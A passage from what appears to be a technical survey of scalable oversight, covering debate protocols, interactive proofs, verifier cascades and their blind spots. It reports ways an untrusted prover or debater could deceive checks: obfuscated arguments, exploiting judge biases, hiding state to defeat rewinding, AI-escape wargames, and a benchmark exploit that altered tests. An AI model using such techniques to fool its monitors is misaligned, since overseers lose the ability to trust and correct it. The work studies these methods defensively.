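| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 56.5% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Auto-J (mixed comparisons) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 71.1% |

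With a target of 80% agreement with people on ChatArena, the chain judged 79.1% of cases. Annotators agreed less with each other on the cases it left undecided. When several annotators judged the same case, an average of 82% sided with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90% on cases the chain had judged. The guarantee is about matching people's preferences, which may be mistaken.

Dorner and colleagues point out that abstentions can bias a comparison between models if the judges abstain more often on some models' answers than on others'.

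Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, got much worse results from the same method with newer judges. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The method should have met an 85% target in about 90% of splits, but it did so in only 46.9% with one chain of judges and 37.0% with another. Their own method, which trains a small network to estimate confidence, raised these figures only to 51.6% and 42.8%.

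Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to failures of the assumption that higher confidence means more agreement. Such failures do sometimes occur, but they can't fully explain the shortfall. A search that tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure has at most a chance δ of choosing a bad one, even if confidence is a poor guide to agreement. Uninformative confidence scores should only make the search stop sooner and leave more cases undecided. Chance variation in the test data could account for some of the missed targets but probably not most of them, so the experiment may have violated the theorem's other assumptions.

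### When the inputs or the models change

All these guarantees assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Cho and Sun also assume that the generator, the verifier and the way they interact stay the same. If any of these changes, the old labels no longer describe the current system.

Suppose a rule releases answers that are wrong 1.2% of the time on familiar questions and 20% of the time on a new type. Once the new type makes up just over a fifth of released answers, the overall error rate exceeds 5%. The automation rate might not change, and the verifier would still give every released answer a perfect score, so only new labels would reveal the problem. The methods for arbitrary streams don't assume that the mix of questions stays the same, but they have to keep consulting an expert after release.

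Replacing the verifier can cause similar problems, because a threshold is set for one model's way of scoring. On the harder financial questions, 12.21% of first-round answers that scored at least 0.95 were wrong. If a new verifier scored all of these answers 1.00, the strict rule would release them. Dorner and colleagues also warn that a judge's bias can vary widely from one generator to another, so the company has to estimate it again for each new generator.

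The guarantee can survive some changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The chain still met each target in more than 90% of splits, and with a target of 85% it judged 55.4% of cases, down from 63.2%. But the questions came from the same collection, so this was a fairly mild test.

The safe course after a change is to collect new labels. A company that replaced its model every three months and needed 5,000 labels each time would need 20,000 a year. If the system automated 25% of questions, the company would have to handle more than 80,000 questions a year before the system saved its experts any work, unless they already did the labelling as part of their normal workload.

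## Protocols in which a human answers a few questions per task

Labels collected before release describe a stream of outputs as a whole, and they go out of date when the questions or the models change. In another approach, the AI system splits its work on each task into steps, and a person judges only one or a few of them. The resulting guarantees apply to each task separately, so they don't depend on where the tasks come from.

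### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier may ask questions. Suppose a wine expert claims that two bottles contain different wines, but the host can't taste a difference. While the expert looks away, the host tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass and asks the expert which bottle it came from. If the wines differ, the expert can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the expert can only guess, and the chance of 20 right answers in a row is less than one in a million.

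Soundness in this field allows a small chance of error, which the verifier can reduce by asking more questions. The chance comes from the verifier's random choices, not from the mix of inputs, so the verifier is unlikely to be wrong on each input, even one that an opponent chose.

Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that an interactive proof with a strong enough prover lets a verifier quickly check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if running it would take exponentially long. When people apply this idea to AI, the generator is the prover.

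### Human judgment as an oracle

Shamir's method requires an exact definition of the task, because the verifier turns the computation into an algebraic formula and tests the formula at points that never come up when the program runs normally. There is no such formula for whether two clauses of a contract conflict. That depends on how people read the clauses, which the verifier can learn only by asking people.

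*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers queries but can't be inspected. A laboratory experiment or a web search can play the same role. A result *relativizes* if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. Shamir's theorem does not relativize, so it fails for some oracles.

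*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as claiming that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is too strict for tasks with a complete formal definition, such as checking a Lean proof. It is also stricter than necessary for human judgment, since a protocol only has to work for the judgments people actually make, not for every conceivable oracle. But nobody has a formula for those judgments, so results that relativize are the safest to rely on.

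### A million steps and one human judgment

*Debate* adds a second prover that argues for the opposite answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, but the honest debater in their version might need an impossible amount of computing power. In the *doubly-efficient debate* protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater can beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than the task itself requires.

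Suppose the question is whether a contract with 1,000 clauses is free of conflicts. There are 499,500 pairs of clauses. The agreed procedure judges each pair and then updates a running count of conflicts, which makes about a million steps. At one minute per pair, a lawyer would need about 8,300 hours to make all the judgments. The debate instead goes as follows:

1. Debater A claims that there are no conflicts and writes out every step, predicting the lawyer's judgment on each pair.
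2. Debater B disputes the claim and names one step as wrong.
3. The verifier looks up that step and the entries it depends on. If the step is arithmetic, the verifier checks it directly. If the step is a judgment, the lawyer reads the two clauses and decides.
4. If the step is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

Suppose clause 212 requires payment within 30 days and clause 847 allows 60. To conclude that the contract has no conflicts, A must either record this pair as compatible or leave it out of the count. B points to that error, and one check settles the debate. If there are no conflicts and A has made no mistakes, A wins whichever step B challenges. The lawyer judges at most one pair, even if the contract has 10,000 clauses.

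The verifier doesn't need to read A's whole record, and B needs only 20 bits to name one of a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for debates in which the verifier reads every message. A states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the procedure, and B chooses the half that contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one step remains, which takes 20 rounds.

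A can also propose the procedure. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and A would suggest a plan for reviewing the studies, justify it and carry it out. B could then challenge any step of the justification or the review.

### What debate assumes

The guarantee fails if B overlooks A's wrong step or deliberately names a correct one instead, because A's false claim then stands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the two models against each other in a zero-sum game, so that B is rewarded for exposing A's errors, but B must also be able to find them. Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

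Both debaters must also predict human judgments accurately without asking anyone. In the contract example, B has to identify which of A's 499,500 predictions the lawyer would reject.

The work must also consist of written steps that a person could check in full, given enough time. A more capable AI system might reach correct conclusions by reasoning that nobody can break down into such steps. If the protocol allows this reasoning, a dishonest debater may be able to give an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw is too hard for the honest debater to find.

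Finally, the basic theorem treats the human's verdicts as correct by definition. This assumption matters because the debaters choose which step the human sees. Suppose the lawyer would wrongly see a conflict in one harmless pair in 10,000, or about 50 pairs in the contract. B can win against a correct answer by naming any of them, so an average error rate of 0.01% could make the debate fail every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to extend their results to a human who is wrong on some queries.

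### When people give different answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for disagreement between people in one version of their protocol. Debater A states the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer yes to each query. The debaters then randomly draw a yes or no answer, using that probability for yes. If debater B objects to a stated probability, the verifier polls people to test it.

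This works only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the result. If changing each probability by at most *x* changes the probability of the final answer by at most *Kx*, the number of human judgments grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. *K* is small for a question about the average opinion in a group, but large for a question about whether an odd number of people would say yes, because one changed answer reverses the result.

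The contract example is also very sensitive to reader error. If one reader in 1,000 sees a conflict in any given harmless pair, checking every pair will produce about 500 false conflicts. In general, the protocol saves human judgments only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is large even when *K* = 1. The verifier must tell whether A's stated probability is off by about 1/600, which takes about 20 million judgments by the protocol's formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the proof they checked in Lean, but any poll that precise needs hundreds of thousands of answers when opinion is evenly divided. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the verifier has to repeat the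 debate to be more confident.

### Why one prover is not enough

Without a second debater, the verifier has no one to point out which part of a computation to check. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a verifier can't overcome this in general. For any number of steps *t*, some computations of that length query an oracle so that the verifier needs a number of queries roughly proportional to *t* to check the result. Allowing a long exchange of questions and answers doesn't remove this barrier, nor does limiting the prover's computing power.

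The proof is another two-worlds argument. In one world the contract has no conflicts, and in the other it has exactly one, in a randomly chosen pair. In the second world, a cheating prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first by reversing the lawyer's verdict on that pair. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs has a 0.2% chance of including the conflicting pair. If it misses that pair, it receives the same messages and verdicts in both worlds. It therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

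Barbara and colleagues use an oracle whose answers are random, whereas human judgments have patterns. For example, a lawyer may know that payment clauses seldom conflict with clauses about office addresses. The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every oracle, but not one that uses such knowledge.

### Robust computations and simple oracles

One way to avoid the limit is to check only computations whose results don't change if a few answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result. To establish a false result, a prover must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so random checks will soon find a false one.

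Suppose a prover claims that most of 100,000 customer-service replies are polite, but human reviewers would judge only 30% of them polite. To support its claim, the prover must falsify at least 20% of the judgments. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first commits to all its questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, which makes later changes detectable. It then proves, without human judgment, that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks entries at random and asks a person those questions. With 14 checks, it has a 95.6% chance of finding a false answer.

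The prover must predict human verdicts very accurately, because the verifier rejects if any checked answer is wrong. An honest prover that mispredicts 1% of verdicts would fail a 14-question check about 13% of the time. If ε were 1%, a 95% chance of catching a false result would take 299 questions, and the same honest prover would fail 95% of the time.

The contract example is not robust, since one overlooked conflict makes the result wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy may make many tasks robust, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a prover that concentrates its lies on one pair. If nine people judged each pair, the prover could hide a conflict by falsifying five of about 4.5 million answers. The verifier would need about 2.7 million random checks, more than five times the number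 of pairs, to have a 95% chance of finding one of the five.

Chen and colleagues' other approach needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree on at most 100 points, so one query at random among a million possible points will expose a false polynomial at least 99.99% of the time. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone has to process the whole database. It is hard to see how this could work for a lawyer's judgment, because a random point on the polynomial doesn't correspond to any question that a lawyer could answer.

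### Rewinding the model

Without the cryptographic hash, a cheating prover asked for entries one at a time could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash with rewinding, which requires the verifier to control the computer on which the prover runs. The verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has fixed its record. It asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answer to it.

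This method also requires a robust computation, and the number of human judgments is again proportional to 1/ε. It doesn't need an honest opponent or cryptographic assumptions. But it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as a file on another computer.

In their main test, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier as the oracle. It classified a handwritten digit from six pixels at a time, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these classifications. Regardless of the number of classifications, the verifier needed only 74 to 80 queries to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation alone.

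The test measured how much work the method takes, not how well it catches a model that tries to cheat. The researchers also selected images for which the vote was robust. They point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority vote without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is more useful when the computation does something complicated with the answers, or when later questions depend on earlier ones.

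### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) add a digital signature to each of the oracle's answers. Their main concern is privacy. For example, an employer may need to check an AI system's claim that an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the employee's medical records. They prove that, in general, no protocol can check such a claim without revealing more than whether it is true, and that debate doesn't help.

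Signatures remove this barrier. A physician answers the prover's questions about the records and signs each answer. The prover then proves, without revealing the answers, that it holds a complete set of signed answers that support the conclusion. The employer can check this proof without asking the physician anything. This method doesn't require a robust computation or an honest opponent, but the employer must trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret.

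Chiesa and colleagues describe this as an alternative approach to scalable oversight. It makes the verifier's job easier but doesn't save any work for the physician, who has to answer every question in the computation. For the contract, a lawyer would have to judge and sign all 499,500 pairs. The method makes more sense when people have already made the judgments, or when many verifiers need to rely on the same ones.

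### When the human may misjudge a check

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the human a different role. The human is now the verifier, who questions a single model about its claim and may make mistakes when checking the replies. Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the human carries out the check correctly.
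- *c* is the lowest probability that the human carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the human makes a mistake. Its chance of passing is therefore at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The human keeps a running score that measures the evidence for the claim, and follows these rules:

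1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each passed check, divide the score by *q̄*.
3. Accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim.
4. Reject the claim if a check fails or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model outputs. If the claim is false, the score can't increase on average from one round to the next, so with δ = 5% the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the claim is true and the model is honest, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds needed, provided the human has time for them.

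One suitable check, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests a claimed product of two matrices. The human multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. This is much less work than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so *q* = 0.5. The table uses assumed values of *c* = 0.98 and *a* = 0.99.

| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
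|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 97% |
| 3 | 13% | 91% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.9% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |

With δ = 5%, the human accepts after five passed checks. More checks protect better against false claims, but they also make a true claim more likely to fail because of a mistake.

The human can also follow up on suspicious replies, as long as a fixed share of rounds uses the standard test. If each round has a 50% chance of using it, and the other questions catch nothing, *q* rises to 0.75 and the human needs 11 passed checks.

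The protocol is much less useful when a single hidden error makes the claim false. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If only one of 100 requirements is violated, even an organizer who never makes a mistake needs 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, while going through the whole list takes 100.

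Zhang and colleagues also compare several small checks with one large one, using a model of how effort and mental load affect mistakes. For a matrix product, five small checks limited false acceptances to 3.3% and accepted true claims at least 91.1% of the time. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices directly accepted 93.8% of true claims but also 6.2% of false ones, missing the 5% target for false acceptances. However, they assumed the mental loads rather than measuring them. When they halved the load assumed for direct multiplication, it met the targets for both true and false claims.

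Anyone who uses the protocol has to justify the value of *c*. The value must hold after any conversation, including one in which the model has tried to mislead the human. Studies of human reviewers, however, usually measure average error rates.

### If a model answers the questions

Debate and random checks can reduce the human's part in a task to a few judgments, but they don't remove it. Even at one judgment per task, a system that handles tens of thousands of tasks needs tens of thousands of human judgments.

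Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to use human judgments only in training. Afterward, the two models still debate, but without a person, and A's answer stands unless B points out a flaw. Their theorem shows that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it or that B will keep using it. If B stops objecting to wrong answers, the system will have no way to detect this.

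A model can also answer the questions in the human's place. The debate theorem still applies, but "correct" now means following from the model's verdicts. If the model misses the conflict between clauses 212 and 847, an honest B can name the right step and still lose. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can act as the checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. Language models used as judges are known to favor answers for their length or position, and a prover could exploit this.

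If a model, rather than a human, answers every question, the debaters, the verifier and the judging model together form a fully automatic verifier, so the limits from computability theory and from missing information apply to the whole system. Finding out how often such systems catch errors in practice takes experiments, including debate games with AI overseers.

An operator can reintroduce human judgment by having a person audit a random sample of the model's verdicts. The sample should come from the steps that debaters actually named, because an opponent can pick steps that the model is likely to misjudge.

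## Experiments on automatic verifiers running without human checks

Experiments can measure how large a verifier's blind spot is, and whether it shrinks when the models improve or the operator adds more checks. They can't prove that a fully automatic verifier is impossible, because a better verifier might pass a test that another one failed. A verifier that passes may also still fail on the next case.

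Researchers need correct answers to measure which errors a verifier misses, so most of these experiments use problems with known answers and hide the answers from the verifier.

### A cheap model checked by another model

In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers every question, and a verifier decides which answers to release and which to replace with a stronger model's. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many wrong answers the verifier releases. Their cheap models, called students, were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The students attempted school word problems from the GSM8K collection or harder problems from MATH. The verifiers were OpenAI models, which saw each problem and the student's working.

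| Problems | Student | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.5 billion parameters | gpt-4o-mini | 12% |
| GSM8K | 14 billion | gpt-4o-mini | 55% |
| Hard MATH | 7 billion | gpt-4o-mini | 42% |
| Hard MATH | 7 billion | gpt-5-mini | 9% |
| Hard MATH | 7 billion | gpt-4.1 | 5% |

When the verifier stayed the same, its blind spot grew as the student improved, then levelled off for the three largest students. Although larger students make fewer mistakes, gpt-4o-mini accepted roughly 40 wrong answers from the 14-billion-parameter student on 300 problems, compared with roughly 20 from the smallest.

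*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern across 15 generators and 15 verifiers, and offers an explanation. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. When a strong generator overlooks a case early, the rest of its solution is usually consistent with that mistake, so the result looks sound.

A stronger verifier shrinks the blind spot, but Rajput and colleagues argue that it also cancels the cascade's cost savings. With gpt-4.1 as the verifier, 46% of the hard MATH answers went to the stronger model. Most of that cost comes from the student's errors, however. The student was wrong on 39% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier would have sent that many onward. Rejections of correct answers account for only about nine percentage points.

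Other measurements vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites one model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The survey also shows that error rates can be much higher when someone looks for weaknesses. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

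Models that check their own work also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer being checked was wrong than when it was correct. At that ratio, if a model rejected 5% of its correct answers, it would accept about 75% of its wrong ones.

### An error rate that the verifier computes for itself

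Cascades also produce training data. When the verifier rejects an answer, the stronger model supplies a replacement, and the operator can train the student on these replacements. If the student improves, fewer questions need the stronger model and the cascade costs less to run.

Rajput and colleagues tested an automatic verifier without human checks, using gpt-4o-mini to verify a 7-billion-parameter student's answers on GSM8K. In each round the student answered new questions, and the researchers retrained it on all the corrections so far. The verifier's estimate of the error rate among the answers the cascade delivered stayed near 3% throughout. The true rate, which the researchers calculated from the known answers, ranged from 14% to 32%.

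The training made both students worse, with three different models supplying the corrections. In some runs the student ended up getting every question wrong, because training on the hardest questions had broken its answer format. Each setup was run only once, so a repeat might turn out differently, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two error rates.

The operator's figures looked good because they came from the verifier. A wrong answer reaches the user only if the verifier accepts it, and the verifier then counts that answer as correct when it estimates the error rate. Its rejection rate is also unreliable, because it can fall either when the student makes fewer mistakes or when its mistakes become more convincing.

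Even a small outside check would have revealed the problem. If the true error rate is 14%, an expert who reads 100 randomly chosen answers should find about 14 mistakes, rather than the three expected from the verifier's estimate.

### What happens if the training works

A successful training loop might still leave many errors, because the student gets corrections only for mistakes that the verifier catches. The mistakes that the verifier consistently misses should therefore make up a growing share of those that remain.

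Since none of their real students improved, Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation. A simple student sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier accepted any answer the student gave on 70% of the possible inputs, and on the rest it compared the student's answer with its own. Whenever it rejected an answer, the simulation supplied the correct one. The table gives averages over 20 runs of eight rounds.

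| Student's training data | Student's error rate | Error rate of delivered answers | Verifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 43.8% | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Corrections of rejected answers | 30.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Corrections and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Everything, with a perfect verifier | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

Training on corrections helped even inside the verifier's blind spot, because some of what the student learned from other inputs carried over. But the student's mistakes became more concentrated in the blind spot. The verifier accepted 76% of them at the start and about 82% by the end. Adding accepted answers to the training data made things worse, because some were wrong and the student learned to repeat them.

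Rajput and colleagues then tried two remedies. One used four verifiers with independent blind spots and rejected an answer if any of them flagged it. This reduced the error rate of delivered answers from 25% to 14% but required four times as much checking. The result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the experiment replaced every rejected answer with a perfect one.

The other remedy was random audits, which supplied right answers for extra training. Auditing 40% of the items reduced the error rate only to 22%. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to most audits falling outside the blind spot, but the blind spot covered 70% of inputs in this simulation, so most random audits should have fallen inside it. A likelier reason is that training couldn't achieve much more. Even the student trained on everything was wrong 24.8% of the time, and the flawed verifier would have accepted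 roughly four-fifths of those mistakes, leaving about 20%. Operators can also use audits to learn that the error rate is 25% and not 5%, but the experiment doesn't count this benefit.

### Why more verifiers add less than expected

The four simulated verifiers had independent blind spots by design, but real models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

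A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine votes with this correlation carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of this kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

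Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a test of which response is better.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect of correlation between checks when an answer must pass several in a row. In the table's example, half of all answers are wrong, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. The table compares independent checks with checks whose verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

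| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are right, if checks are independent | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The later checks are less effective because a wrong answer that has already passed four checks is probably one that this kind of verifier tends to accept. If the verifier always accepts some errors, even unlimited checks won't remove them. In the same example, if a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, at most 90.9% of accepted answers can be right.

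These are calculations from a model, not measurements, and they treat all the checks as equally good. Han concludes that money is better spent on a different kind of check, such as a tool or another source of evidence, than on repeating the same one. More checks can make the accepted answers less reliable if they remove right answers faster than the most convincing wrong ones.

### Three verifiers and an open problem

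An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare an AI's output with. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a team of AI agents searching for informal proofs about error-correcting codes, which let a message survive damage in transmission. The agents tried to determine what share of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message becomes unrecoverable. Earlier work had shown only that the limit lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

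The researchers logged 51,754 observations over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694. When an agent claimed to have a complete proof, three verifiers based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it. The system would accept a proof only if all three approved.

Twelve proofs reached the verifiers, and the system rejected every one. For ten of them, the Claude verifier returned no usable output, either because the software couldn't parse its response or because the connection failed. The system recorded each missing verdict as a rejection, so it couldn't have accepted those ten proofs even if they had been perfect. The runs finished normally, and the operator got no warning that one of the verifiers wasn't working.

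In three cases the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected. All three proofs concluded that the answer was 2/3, and Gemini's review of one called it "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with only the Gemini verifier would have reported a solution three times. Ten of the twelve proofs came from a run in which Gemini was also the prover, so Gemini wrote at least one of the three proofs it approved.

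Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models provided important protection. This is plausible, but no expert examined the three disputed proofs, so nobody has confirmed that GPT was right. They also didn't test whether a second review by Gemini would have caught the same errors.

The reviews caused another problem. The system saved results that looked useful from both proofs and reviews in a shared library for later agents. Of 93 results added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a reviewer's correction of a faulty calculation, which the система stored as an established fact about the problem. About 12% of the library's later answers to agents cited at least one result of this kind. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this misled the agents.

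### Weak models overseeing stronger ones

The blind spot's growth with the generator's ability matters most for plans in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made an early attempt to measure how such supervision changes with the gap in ability. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it:

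- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players.
- In Debate, a judge reads two models' arguments and tries to pick the correct side.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a harmful feature hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company.

Engels and colleagues rated each model using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They gave each model separate scores as overseer and as opponent in each game, then fitted lines relating these scores to the model's general Elo rating, taken from a public chatbot ranking.

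They used the lines to model a chain of supervision. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if the oversight succeeds and then oversees a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each give only 49% overall. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the modelled chance of success was:

| Game | Chance that every step succeeds |
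|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Larger gaps reduced the chances of success further.

These are projections for prompted role-play, not measurements of how often real supervision fails. Nobody ran the chains, and the calculation assumes the fitted lines continue and the steps are independent. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden features worked, not because they hid them better.

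Experiments on newer models have tested single steps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge its answers. In one condition, the judge received only the strong model's defense of its answer. In the other, it also received a critique from a second copy of the strong model.

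The critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. In those three, the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

The two groups differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and in whether the judge checked the critic's points or just summarised them. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. It does fit the theory of debate, which requires an opponent able to find the flaw. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than the rebuttals.

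*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for AI judges on questions about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they read such debates.

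Carro and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt fully automated supervision. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that debate doesn't reliably improve a model's judgments. Both models were still right far more often than the people, perhaps because they already knew many of the answers.

### A verifier that agreed with people

Some automatic verifiers do very well. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built one for tasks in which an AI agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of existing scientific software. The verifier runs the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares the results with those of the real software, allowing for small numerical differences.

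After finalizing the verifier's settings, the researchers tested it on 1,200 new outputs. It accepted three of 800 wrong outputs and rejected six of 400 correct ones. Two people then judged 200 of these outputs without seeing the verifier's decisions, and settled their disagreements afterwards. The verifier matched the final human judgment on 196 of the 200, while the two people had initially agreed on 192.

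This is good evidence that automatic verification can be as reliable as a careful person under favourable conditions. The real software supplies the correct output, so the verifier's only hard task is to judge whether two outputs are equivalent. Its few mistakes mostly concerned tiny numerical differences and different ways of describing the same three-dimensional shape.

People also had to establish the figure of 196. The verifier accepted two of the 100 outputs that people judged wrong, and with a sample of that size, the true rate at which it accepts wrong outputs could be as high as about 7%.

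The wrong outputs in the test were correct ones that had been deliberately changed, for example by using a wrong unit or distorting a shape. Han warns that a verifier can catch errors like these and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The agents' real errors may have been easier to catch than the deliberate ones, since more than half of the attempts that Li and colleagues examined gave the same output for different inputs.

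Most tasks don't come with software that supplies the right output, so someone has to write a verifier for each. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write verifiers for programming and customer-service tasks without seeing a correct solution. The verifiers mainly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, verifiers made with the researchers' own method accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

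Missing verdicts were a problem here too. One of the other methods had the best record on the Terminal-Bench attempts it judged, but it gave no verdict on 67 of 189. When Zhang and colleagues counted the missing verdicts as errors, its agreement with the official verdicts was barely better than chance.

The official verifiers, which people wrote, more often err by accepting wrong work. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of 500 programming tasks that experts had already reviewed. The tests for 26 of those tasks still accepted wrong solutions. They also cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could alter.

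### When models choose to escalate

A system can reduce these risks by escalating the cases it is likely to get wrong, if it can identify them. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models decide when to escalate. The models predicted human decisions or behaviour, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

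In the main test, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

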